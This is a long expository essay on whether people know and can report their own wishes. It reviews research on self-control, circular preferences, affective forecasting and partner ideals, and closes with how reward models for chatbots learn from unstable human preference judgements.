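Milyavskaya and colleagues also asked how people resisted. Participants reminded themselves of their goals in 29 per cent of cases, promised themselves they could give in later in 27 per cent, used willpower in 21 per cent, distracted themselves in 20 per cent and left the situation in 10 per cent. The odds of resisting successfully were 2.28 times as high when people used willpower as when they didn't, and the ratio was the same for changing the situation, although a leading theory of self-control predicts that changing the situation should work better. People who had just given in might have been less likely to report using any method, which would make every method look more effective than it is.

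Anna can promise herself to give in later without deciding whether health matters more than pleasure, because she pursues each at a different time. Many everyday conflicts may end like this. Someone who watched her refuse cake at three and eat it at eight would learn more about when she pursues each goal than about which one she ranks higher.

People with good self-control may be especially good at such arrangements. Hofmann and colleagues found that they resisted desires less often than other people did, and reported weaker desires and less conflict. A separate group of 69 people rated how problematic each kind of desire is for the average person, and by those ratings, too, the desires of people with good self-control were less problematic. This makes it less likely that they had the same temptations as everyone else and merely overlooked the conflict.

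*Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel, Friese and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on four sets of daily-life data from 559 people. Those with more self-control again reported weaker conflicts. They were also more likely to act on desires that conflicted with nothing, but not noticeably less likely to act on conflicting ones. People who showed more of this pattern, which the paper calls "strategic indulgence", were in a slightly better mood on balance.

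The evidence linking self-control to indulgence is less secure than the evidence linking it to weaker conflict. Wenzel and colleagues had explored the first two datasets before they registered their predictions. In the other two, the link between self-control and indulgence was only about a third as large (.11 against .32) and could have been due to chance. The data also don't show that anyone planned their indulgences. Perhaps people with good habits just have free evenings. Either way, Anna could experience little conflict without having worked out how to rank her goals, because she seldom has to choose between them.

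### Whether resisting uses up self-control

Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister also attributed some failures of resistance to ego depletion. Baumeister's theory is that self-control draws on a limited resource, so each act of restraint leaves less for the next. If this is right, we can infer little about Anna's priorities from her eating cake after a day of resisting temptation, because she may have run out of the self-control to act on them.

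To test the theory outside the laboratory, Hofmann and colleagues scored each participant on how often and how recently they had resisted a desire that day. Participants with higher scores were more likely to give in to the next desire they tried to resist, but the effect was small. For example, resisting one desire about two hours ago and another about six hours ago would add 10 points to a person's score in the evening. The study estimated that this would raise their chance of giving in from 17 per cent to about 22 per cent. The key statistical test only just reached the usual threshold (p = .04).

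When Hofmann and colleagues published this result, they could call depletion well documented in the laboratory. Since then, two large replications have found very small effects, neither reliably different from zero. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested more than 2,000 people and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations. In 2021, Vohs herself led a project in 36 laboratories that tested more than 3,500 people and found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations.

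These experiments used tasks lasting minutes, so they don't rule out an effect from a whole day of restraint. But they remove the main reason for preferring depletion to other explanations of the Würzburg pattern. For example, a stressful day could give Anna more desires to resist and also make her worse at resisting them. Hofmann and colleagues controlled for the time of day and the strength of each desire, but not for how hard a particular day was. The figures for how often people felt conflict, resisted and gave in don't depend on depletion theory. But without the theory, we no longer have a general reason to disregard the choices people make in the evening.

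### Three jobs and no winner

Suppose Anna has offers from a bank, a newspaper and a school, and cares about pay, interest and free time.

| | Pay | Interest | Free time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Newspaper | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| School | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

If she compares the jobs two at a time and takes whichever is better on more criteria, the bank beats the newspaper on pay and free time, and the newspaper beats the school on pay and interest. But the school beats the bank on interest and free time, so the comparisons don't give her an overall ranking, even though each of her three goals ranks the jobs consistently.

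Anna could avoid the circle by weighting the goals. Suppose a first place is worth three points, a second two and a third one, and pay counts for half of the total, interest for 30 per cent and free time for 20 per cent. The bank then scores 2.2, the newspaper 2.1 and the school 1.7, whereas with equal weights all three jobs would score 2. Conflicting goals can therefore still produce a single ranking, provided that she has weights and keeps to them.

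In 1954 the economist Kenneth May tested whether people's preferences can form a circle. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. One was very intelligent, plain and well off, another was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. As with Anna's jobs, each option beat one of the others on two of the three criteria. The students preferred the first to the second by 39 to 23, the second to the third by 57 to 5, and the third to the first by 33 to 29, so the group's majorities formed a circle. The individual choices of 17 students also formed a circle, always in the direction expected if they chose the partner who was better on more criteria. The other 45 students ranked the partners consistently.

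All 17 circles ran the same way, but this doesn't rule out carelessness. If each student had answered each question at random, with odds matching the group's proportions, about 19 students would have produced this circle and only about one the reverse. The reverse circle requires preferring the third partner to the second, which hardly anyone did. Each student answered each question only once, so May couldn't tell a settled circular preference from three uncertain answers.

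Later experiments asked people the same questions many times. In 1969 Amos Tversky used five gambles, each with a slightly better chance of winning and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. Some people tended to choose the larger prize when the odds were similar but the better odds when they were far apart, so their preferences again formed a circle. Tversky had selected these participants because they seemed likely to behave this way.

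### Consistent each time, different over time

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that much of this evidence confuses circular preferences with changing ones. Suppose that on a third of days Anna thinks about pay and ranks the jobs bank, newspaper, school. On another third she thinks about how interesting the work is and ranks them newspaper, school, bank, and on the rest she thinks about free time and ranks them school, bank, newspaper. She then prefers the bank to the newspaper, the newspaper to the school, and the school to the bank, each on two days out of three. Her most frequent choices form a circle, even though her ranking on any given day is consistent.

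This can be tested, because any consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices that make up a circle. If someone always has a consistent ranking, however often it changes, the percentages for those three choices can't add up to more than 200. Anna's add up to exactly 200. May's students chose in the direction of the circle 63, 92 and 53 per cent of the time, which adds up to 208, but with 62 students an excess of 8 could easily be chance. Their answers are therefore compatible with consistent rankings, if some students' priorities shifted between questions.

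Regenwetter and colleagues applied these tests to earlier data and to a new experiment, in which 18 people made each choice between gambles 20 times. Changing but consistent rankings could account for nearly all of the results. The test is easy to pass with three options, since two-thirds of all possible combinations of percentages would pass, but it is much harder with the five gambles in these experiments. It also assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent, which critics have disputed. Truly circular preferences may exist, but they are probably much rarer than the early experiments suggested.

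If Anna's preferences were circular, no job would be best for her even at a single moment. If they are consistent but changeable, her friend can ask her today and get a usable answer, but he may get a different one next week. Asking her many times and going by her most frequent answers would be worse, because it would make her preferences look circular when they never were. He would do better to find out which goal was on her mind each time she answered.

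### Whether one side of a conflict is the real wish

When Anna resists the cake, many people would say she really wants to lose weight, because that is the wish she approves of. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt developed a similar idea in 1971. He argued that people have desires about their desires. An addict who craves a drug but wants not to be moved by the craving has made the desire to abstain his own, and he acts against it if he takes the drug. On this account, a friend should look for the goal a person endorses on reflection, however strong the opposing desire is.

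This fits how people in Würzburg described themselves. They called one side a desire and the other a goal, and often tried to resist the desire. But those terms came from the questionnaire, and people's sense of conflict depended partly on their standards. Hofmann and colleagues found that perfectionists reported more conflict than other people. People with a strong sense of entitlement reported less, although outside raters judged their desires, if anything, slightly more problematic. Someone who always sided with the endorsed goal would help a perfectionist deny herself harmless pleasures and would rarely have reason to question an entitled person's whims.

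A person's considered view can also be worse than the inclination it conflicts with. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery. He can't do it, and he blames himself for being weak. When he reflects, he repeats what his society taught him, and his reluctance comes from his affection for Jim. Defenders of reflection can reply that Huck would endorse helping Jim if he thought about it more. That may be true, but then his friends couldn't go by what he sincerely endorsed at the time.

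Alternatively, neither desire alone is Anna's wish. She wants both to be slimmer and to eat the cake, so a good answer has to do something for each desire. She might have a small slice, or eat cake at parties but not at home. The evidence that people postpone desires, and act on them freely when nothing is at stake, suggests that they often treat their own conflicts this way. This view also explains why Anna could object if her friend removed every cake from her life, even though he was serving a goal she had chosen.

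But "both" leaves open how much of each, and some conflicts leave no room for compromise. Anna can't half accept the job at the bank, and a recovering alcoholic may be unable to have just one small drink. With the cake, Anna's friend could suggest a slice now and a swim tomorrow, and let her correct him. With the job, he would need to know how much free time she would give up for the extra pay, and she may not have decided.

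## Whether people can report what they want

When Anna's friend suggests a compromise and lets her correct him, he assumes she can tell him what she wants. Suppose she takes the job at the bank and says she wanted it for the pay. She could be wrong about whether she wants the job, why she chose it, how much she will enjoy it, or whether she will still want it in ten years. She could be right about some of these and wrong about others.

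Psychologists check people's reports of what they want against evidence such as whom they are attracted to, what they do or how they later feel. A mismatch doesn't always mean that the report was false. If Slovic is right that people often construct a preference when someone asks, Anna may have had no preference to report until she was asked. If her goals vary with the situation, her answer may have been accurate when she gave it, even if she chose differently in another situation.

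### Ideal partners and real ones

Romantic attraction is a useful test of whether people know what they want now, because they can describe an ideal partner and researchers can then see whom they like. For *Sex differences in mate preferences revisited* (2008), Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel asked people about their ideals before a speed-dating event. As usual, men said they cared more about looks, and women said they cared more about earning prospects. But this difference did not appear in whom they wanted to see again. Eastwick (2011) reports that the speed-daters' own ideals also did not predict their interest at the event or over the following month. A later meta-analysis of 95 studies from 15 countries, described in The University of Texas at Austin's *Review of research calls into question sex differences* (2013), again found no sex difference in how much looks and earning prospects mattered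 once people had met.

In *Mate preferences do predict attraction and choices in the early stages*, Li, Yong and colleagues dispute this. They think men and women like much the same things in an ideal partner but differ in what they most want to avoid. If everyone at a speed-dating event is a student with good prospects, nobody's wish to avoid a partner with poor prospects can affect their choices. When Li and colleagues included people who were low in status or attractiveness, stated preferences did predict choices. Preferences may also affect choices before anyone meets. Kurzban and Weeden (2007) studied over 10,000 customers of a speed-dating company and found that the preferences customers advertised predicted which events they attended.

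*A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024), the largest test so far, surveyed 10,358 people in 43 countries. Participants rated how desirable 35 qualities were in an ideal partner. They also rated their actual partner or, if they were single, the person they most wanted to be with on the same qualities, and reported how drawn they were to that person.

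Eastwick and colleagues subtracted the average ratings of ideals and partners to remove the effect of what nearly everyone wants, which Driebe and colleagues also removed in their 13-year study. If Anna rates being religious at 8 when the average is about 5, this method tests whether she is happier with someone more religious than the average partner.

People were 0.37 standard deviations more attracted to a partner who fitted the average participant's ideals one standard deviation better. For fit with a person's own distinctive ideals, the figure was 0.19, or 0.11 after allowing for fit with the average ideals. Stated preferences for single qualities mattered even less. One standard deviation more of a quality went with 0.27 standard deviations more attraction on average, and 0.31 among people who said they wanted that quality one standard deviation more than others did. So if Anna described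 the partner most people want, she would be largely right about her own tastes, but she would be poor at reporting how they differ from other people's.

The study also ranked the 35 qualities by how desirable participants said each one was, and by how closely each one was related to attraction. The two rankings were mostly similar, but there were some large gaps, especially between how desirable women said looks were and how closely looks were related to their attraction.

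| Quality | Women: stated rank | Women: rank by link with attraction | Men: stated rank | Men: rank by link with attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 18 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Sexy | 23 | 5 | 17 | 6 |
| Nice body | 28 | 17 | 18 | 13 |
| Ambitious | 22 | 24 | 25 | 22 |
| Financially secure | 17 | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Good job | 18 | 21 | 27 | 20 |

Women may underestimate how much they care about looks, but attraction can also affect how people see their partners, so a woman might find a man sexy because she loves him. In an experiment described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the warm version found his accent and appearance attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating, though they were essentially the same in both versions. Participants in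 the 43-country study rated their own partners, and Eastwick and colleagues expect weaker effects when researchers use the partners' descriptions of themselves.

### Intentions and actions

Checking what people say they want against what they do seems simpler. Prestwich (2015) reports in *Implementation intentions* that about half of people who intend to do something for their health don't do it. If Anna says she wants to exercise and then doesn't, her friend might suspect that she never wanted to.

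People's intentions still predict their behaviour fairly well. In a 2002 review of earlier meta-analyses, the psychologist Paschal Sheeran found an average correlation of .53 between the two. Most of the mismatches were people who intended to act but didn't. About half of those who intended to act failed to, whereas only about 7 per cent of those who didn't intend to act did so anyway. So if Anna says she doesn't intend to take up running, she probably won't.

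Part of this correlation could arise because people who already exercise also say they intend to. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore combined 47 experiments that changed participants' intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations compared with a control group, and behaviour then changed by 0.36. Intentions seem to affect what people do, though some of the experiments may also have changed behaviour in other ways, such as by teaching skills.

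Someone can fail to act on an intention she really has. Anna may lack the money for a gym or the time to go, and Prestwich notes that intentions have less effect when people lack control over the behaviour. She may also forget, or miss her chance. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer asks people to make if-then plans, such as "If it is Tuesday at six, I will go to the pool." In 2006, he and Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans and found that they improved people's success by about 0.65 standard deviations. A plan about when to swim would do little for someone who didn't want to swim, so many of those who fail without a plan probably meant what they said.

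Other people who don't act on their intentions may have changed their minds. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, a review of research on physical activity, suggests that many factors that affect whether people act on their intentions may work by making those intentions more or less stable. If Anna intended in January to swim but had changed her mind by March, the fact that she didn't swim in March doesn't show that she misreported her intention in January.

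### Reasons for a choice

Anna may know that she wants the job at the bank but not why. Nisbett and Wilson claim that people often can't observe what caused their choices. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned its position, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

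In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then named a detergent. The words made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such sets, the word pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. But some of them may have been right. If 10 per cent would have said "Tide" without the word pairs, about half of those who said it after memorising them would have said it anyway.

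Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their choices much as an outsider would, from general ideas about what usually causes what. The main evidence comes from a study by Nisbett and Bellows, in which women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor. The researchers varied five facts about her, such as whether she had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. These readers judged the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced them. Other women, the observers, read only a one-sentence description of each fact and said how it would influence them. The table shows how closely the readers' reports matched the observers' guesses and the facts' actual effects.

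| Quality judged | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Likeability | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

Both the readers and the observers (.98) were accurate about intelligence but not about the other qualities. The observers were women who knew almost nothing about the applicant, yet they gave nearly the same answers as the women who had judged her. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that both groups had relied on the same general ideas.

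Critics object that the two groups had different information, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of introspection. Introspection may have helped the readers a little while the length of the file confused them a little, leaving them about as accurate as the observers despite knowing something the observers didn't. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the test is confounded if the similarity between the groups is used as evidence. A fairer comparison would give observers the whole file and the reader's judgements, so that they lacked only her experience of making those judgements.

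The correlations are also imprecise, because each compares averages for only five facts. A correlation of .14 is then compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.85 to .91. Averages may also hide individuals who reported accurately, since the spilled coffee could have made some readers like the applicant more and others like her less.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also note that they didn't test whether people could report accurately if interrupted while deciding. They think people know their own evaluations and plans better than observers do, so the paper's claim is mostly about causes.

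Research on the question has been patchy since. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) complain that nobody had continued the original research. They propose a new way to study the question using choice blindness, in which people explain choices they never made. The stockings and the switched photographs both suggest that a person's confident explanation of a choice is weak evidence of what caused it. When Anna says she took the bank job for the pay, her friend could learn more by asking whether she would still take it if the school offered the same salary.

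### Goals that people pursue for poor reasons

The reasons people give for pursuing a goal can reveal something about the goal, even if those reasons are unreliable as explanations. In 1999 Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot asked students to list personal goals and rate four reasons for pursuing each one: because it was enjoyable, because they believed it was important, because they would otherwise feel guilty or ashamed, and because someone else wanted them to. They scored each goal by adding the first two ratings and subtracting the other two, and called goals with high scores self-concordant.

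Suppose Anna rates her goal of becoming a manager from 1 to 9 on four reasons for pursuing it, giving 3 for enjoyment, 5 for importance, 6 for guilt and 7 for pressure from others. The goal's self-concordance score, which measures how well it fits her, is 3 + 5 − 6 − 7 = −5. She is committed to the goal, but it fits her badly. Sheldon and Elliot found that students put more effort into self-concordant goals, were more likely to reach them, and gained more well-being when they did.

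Later studies have supported much of this, but not all. Sheldon and colleagues reported in 2004 that people with more self-concordant goals were happier in the United States, China, South Korea and Taiwan. Kaitlyn Werner and colleagues confirmed in 2016 that students made more progress on such goals, but found that this was because the goals felt easier, not because the students tried harder. In 2019 Sheldon, Prentice and Osin had people rate possible goals for self-concordance before choosing among them. These people chose more goals that psychologists consider intrinsically rewarding, such as personal growth. People may therefore partly know that a goal fits them badly but not consider this unless asked.

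These ratings would predict very little if people knew nothing about their own motivation. But people may still be wrong about why they pursue a goal. Anna may call a goal enjoyable because it is going well, or blame her father for one that is going badly. The ratings also measure a different kind of misfit from the one between goals and implicit motives, since people can't report that one by rating their reasons.

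### Predicted and actual enjoyment

To choose between jobs, Anna also has to predict how each will make her feel. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert call this affective forecasting. People are usually right about whether an experience will be pleasant. *Do We Know What We Enjoy?* gives the example that most of us can tell in advance whether we will find sushi delicious or disgusting. But people tend to expect stronger and longer-lasting feelings than they later report, which Wilson and Gilbert call the impact bias. *Be optimistic or be cautious?* cites five experiments that found such overestimates for trips, major purchases, family visits, academic failures and dental appointments.

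In a 1998 study by Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues, young academics expected to be much less happy for several years if their university refused them a permanent post. Former candidates who had been refused one were about as happy as those who had received one. The predictions came from different people, however, so the comparison could be misleading. Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert avoided this problem in 2003 by following students whose university assigned them to halls of residence by lottery. The students expected to be much happier in the desirable halls than in the undesirable ones, but a year later the two groups differed little in happiness.

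Wilson and Gilbert offer two explanations. The first is that people imagining an event forget everything else that will be happening. Anna pictures herself at the bank, but not her commute, her friends or her sore knee, which will affect her mood wherever she works. The second is that people underestimate how well they will come to terms with a disappointment.

In 2012 Linda Levine and colleagues argued that much of the apparent error in people's predictions of their feelings comes from how researchers ask the questions. Before an election, a researcher might ask Ben how happy he will be if his candidate loses, and Ben imagines how he will feel when thinking about the loss. A few weeks after the loss, the researcher asks how happy he is in general, without mentioning the election. Ben is thinking about his holiday when he answers, so he reports a different feeling from the one he predicted.

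Levine and colleagues used an election and an exam to test whether people overestimate their future feelings because they misread the question. When participants were asked before and after the event how they would feel or did feel about it, their predictions were accurate. When they were asked both times about their feelings in general, they overestimated, and most had misread the first question as one about the event. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that this account ignored much of the evidence for the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strong future feelings will be and how long they will last. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* still describes the existence of the bias as debated. The debate is mainly about strength, since Levine and colleagues raised fewer doubts that people overestimate how long feelings last.

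Researchers may also have looked harder for errors than for successes. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* notes that 66 per cent of the articles in two meta-analyses had words such as "error", "bias" or "failure" in their titles, though some studies have found accurate predictions and others underestimates. *Using emotion to guide decisions* studied medical students ranking hospital training programmes and people making other large decisions. Participants predicted how intense their emotions would be more accurately than how often or how long they would feel them. The medical students who predicted intensity more accurately were more satisfied with their programmes several months later.

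Overestimating the strength of her feelings may not matter for Anna's decision. If she expects a happiness of 9 at the newspaper and 4 at the bank, and the true figures would be 7 and 5, she is still right that she would be happier at the newspaper. Misjudging how long her feelings would last can do more harm. Suppose the bank's salary would delight her for a month, while the newspaper's interesting work would please her a little less but for years. She could correctly predict which job she would enjoy more in the first weeks and still choose the one she would enjoy less overall.

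As with the snacks in Amsterdam, a mistaken prediction needn't mean she is wrong about her goal. If she has misjudged the bank, her friend could help by introducing her to people who work there.

### Wishes ten years from now

Anna's wishes may also change after she makes her decision. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson reported studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some participants said how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others said how much they expected theirs to change over the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, the change that 28-year-olds expected with the change that 38-year-olds remembered, since both covered the ages from 28 to 38. At every age, people expected to change less than those ten years older remembered changing. The researchers called this the end of history illusion.

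In one study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay an average of only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now. The first group seemed to overestimate how long their tastes would last. But people may also pay less for an old favourite because they have already seen it or because its best singer has left.

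One weakness of comparing age groups is that the 28-year-olds and the 38-year-olds are different people who grew up at different times. People may also remember more change than occurred. To check for this, Quoidbach and colleagues used data from an American survey that had measured people's personalities twice, about ten years apart. The measured changes were closer to the remembered changes than to the predicted ones. But two measurements of the same person differ partly by chance. If random errors on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of half a point, a person's two ratings would differ by 0.56 points on average even if nobody had changed.

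Predicting no change can also be the most sensible answer. Suppose Anna's openness is 5 out of 7, and she thinks it equally likely to be 4 or 6 in ten years. If she has to give one number, her best guess is 5. A researcher would then record that she expects no change, though she is certain she will change by one point.

Some people who expect little change may know how traits usually develop. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted but expected no further increase. This fits evidence that openness increases until adolescence and then levels off. The illusion may also depend on culture. In four studies reported in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected to change less than they remembered changing, whereas Chinese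 participants expected about as much change as they remembered.

There is better evidence that people underestimate change in general. Wright and colleagues compared laypeople's beliefs about how much people change with results from long-running surveys. Laypeople underestimated changes in personality traits in 90 to 100 per cent of the comparisons, but changes in health in only 29 to 43 per cent. This method avoids the problem of comparing age groups, but the participants weren't predicting their own futures, and personality traits are different from goals.

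People aren't good at remembering their earlier wishes either. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students changed their opinion after writing an essay against it. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. Driebe and colleagues measured speed-daters' partner ideals 13 years apart and found that the participants were hardly better at describing how their ideals had changed. If many people forget past changes like this, they remember less change than occurred, and Quoidbach and colleagues may have understated the end-of-history illusion.

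Anna's present wishes can still be useful for planning. If a friend knows that she will change, but not in which direction, what she wants at 30 may be his best guide to what she will want at 40. But he should prefer plans that she can revise.

### Telling a wrong report from a changed wish

On this evidence, people report well on plans they have the means to carry out soon, on what they don't plan to do, and on whether they will find something pleasant. They can also usually describe the qualities that most people want in a partner. They are less reliable about how their tastes differ from other people's, how long a feeling will last, and why they made a choice. It is harder to judge how well they report a general aim such as health, because researchers have no single act or feeling to compare the report with.

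Few of these studies can show that someone misreported a wish she had at the time. Eastwick and colleagues had this problem with a separate sample of 1,585 Americans, who described their ideals and then rated a partner or a person they desired about three and a half months later. Among the 189 who had found a partner in between, distinctive ideals predicted attraction fairly well (0.24). Among the 687 who had stayed single, they didn't predict it (0.01). In the main study, where people answered everything in one sitting, the figure for single people was 0.19. Perhaps those who stayed single had changed their ideals after rejections. Or perhaps single people see someone they like as matching their ideals only when they have just described those ideals. The researchers didn't ask about ideals again, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

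A better study would ask people what they want several times, at short intervals. Participants who are single would describe their ideals in the morning, then meet, in random order, ten strangers whose qualities other people had already rated. After each meeting, they would say how attracted they were and whether they wanted a second date, which the researchers would then arrange. In the evening, they would describe their ideals again. The researchers would have a random half skip the morning questions, to check whether describing an ideal changes whom people like.

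Suppose Anna says in the morning that patience attracts her, meets a series of strangers during the day, and says the same thing in the evening, but was no more attracted to the patient strangers than to the others. If this happened on several days, the best explanation would be that her report was wrong, since her stated ideal stayed the same. If she instead stopped mentioning patience in the evening, the order of the meetings would help to explain why. She probably corrected a mistake if patience made no difference even with the first strangers, but her wish probably changed if patience attracted her in the first five and not in the last five.

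The researchers would also have to ask separately what attracts Anna and what she wants in a partner. She may know that she falls for impatient men and want a patient one for that reason.

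## What happens when a machine learns wishes from answers and behaviour

A dating app that learned from the men Anna liked would keep showing her impatient men, while one that learned from her description of a good partner would show her patient ones. Anyone who builds a system to act on people's wishes faces a similar choice between learning from their answers and from their behaviour. Both vary from day to day, and a program that learns from either has to make assumptions about why they vary.

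### From choices to scores

The standard way to learn a reward function from answers is to have people compare pairs of options, such as two answers from a chatbot. The program gives each option a score and assumes that the chance of someone choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the scores:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and its curve is a logistic function. The table shows what the model implies if a person's answers on different occasions are independent.

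| Difference in score | Chance of choosing the higher-scoring option | Chance that two answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 1.8 | 86% | 76% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 98% |

Suppose Anna must decide which of two patients gets the only available kidney. Patient A would gain 25 years of life, has two elderly dependants, has waited five years and could work 10 hours a week afterwards. Patient B would gain 20 years, has one elderly dependant, has waited seven years and could work 30 hours. A's weight is normal and B is overweight. If Anna gives 0.3 points for each year of life gained, 0.8 for each dependant, 0.2 for each year of waiting, 0.01 for each weekly working hour and 0.1 for normal weight, A leads by 1.5 + 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.8 points. The model predicts that she will choose A 86 per cent of the time.

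A program estimates these weights by starting with a guess, calculating how likely Anna's actual choices would be under those weights, and adjusting them to make those choices as likely as possible. Chatbot answers can't be reduced to a short list of features, so developers train a neural network to score each answer. They then train the chatbot with that network as the reward function, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

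The program sets the difference between the scores only by how consistently Anna chooses. If she always chose A, it would fit a large difference, and if she wavered, it would fit a small one. It therefore can't distinguish someone who hardly cares who gets the kidney from someone who cares a great deal but finds the case hard.

A comparison also doesn't record why someone preferred an option, or whether she was thinking of herself or of the public. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 people's descriptions, in their own words, of how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, but some people meant that the system should cite sources, others that it should follow expert opinion, and others that it should offer unpopular views. People also distinguished what a system should do by default from what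 it should do when asked, which a choice between two answers can't record.

### The same patients, ten times

Developers usually ask each question once. To test whether that is enough, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people 60 pairs of hypothetical kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analysed only those who gave at least 300 responses, 19 and 52 people respectively.

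They measured stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient she chose more often. Stability was at least 99 per cent for pairs on which nearly everyone agreed. For the four pairs that divided participants, it was between 86 and 90 per cent, so people departed from their usual answer 10 to 14 per cent of the time. The paper's abstract gives a wider range of 10 to 18 per cent for controversial cases.

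Anna's two patients come from the second study, in which 63 per cent of answers favoured patient A and average stability was 86 per cent. Another pair split the answers 53 to 47, yet stability was again 86 per cent. The near-even split therefore came mostly from people disagreeing with one another, and partly from people changing their own answers.

Haste doesn't seem to explain why people answered the same question differently at different times. For the three divisive pairs in the second study, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair). They could also undo each choice before confirming it, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of trials. Their answers varied more when the two patients' estimated scores were close, as the logistic model predicts.

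Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared what the models predicted for every possible pair of patients. With one common method, two models of the same person agreed about 80 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 74 per cent or so for models of two different people. But a single session has too few answers to recover a person's rule exactly. When the researchers simulated participants who followed one fixed rule perfectly, models of their sessions agreed only about 88 per cent of the time. More than half of the disagreement between Anna's Monday and Tuesday models could therefore arise even if she hadn't changed at all.

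Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study with a similar design. Of the 1,410 people who took part, they analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. These people changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair of patients. Answers were most stable when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Models fitted to sessions further apart also agreed less, though the correlation was small (−.12).

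Keswani and colleagues then trained three kinds of program to predict answers left out of the training data. They compared the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable with the 147 who were relatively stable on both measures. The error rate was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group, depending on the program. Some of this gap is unavoidable. If Anna gives her usual answer to a question 86 per cent of the time, even a program with her exact weights would get 14 per cent of her answers wrong.

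But steady noise would not make predictions worse over time. In three of four tests with the unstable group, a program trained on one session predicted answers less accurately the later they were given. These people's priorities may have shifted, or they may have become more careless.

Other participants came to rely more heavily on the features they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been tired, or may have worked out what mattered to them. A system acting for them should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but the choices look the same in both.

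Comparisons of chatbot answers may be less stable still. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74 per cent when they had first called one answer much better, and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better. If people had only two options, 68 per cent agreement would correspond to a score difference of about 1.4. This conversion is rough because participants could also call the answers about equal, and ten people are too few for a precise estimate.

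### Whether wavering means there is no wish

Suppose Anna chooses patient A 86 per cent of the time. If people have fixed values and make random errors, she may slightly prefer A and sometimes misjudge the patients. But she may instead follow two firm rules, putting years of life first on six days out of seven and time on the waiting list first on the seventh. She would then choose A 86 per cent of the time without ever making a mistake.

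A group average is even harder to interpret. If someone tossed a coin each time they saw a pair, the patient they happened to choose more often would get about 59 per cent of their choices over 20 showings. So if a third of participants tossed coins and the rest always chose the same patient in each pair, average stability would be 86 per cent, the same as if everyone had a mild preference with a score difference of 1.8.

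The spread of individual results rules out the simplest explanations. For Anna's two patients, 20 people always gave the same answer, and only four chose each patient about half the time. If everyone had had a score difference of 1.8, between 5 and 22 per cent would have been perfectly consistent, depending on how often they saw the pair, but nearly 40 per cent were. The case was evidently easy for some people and close for others, but the results don't show whether a person who found it close had a weak preference or none.

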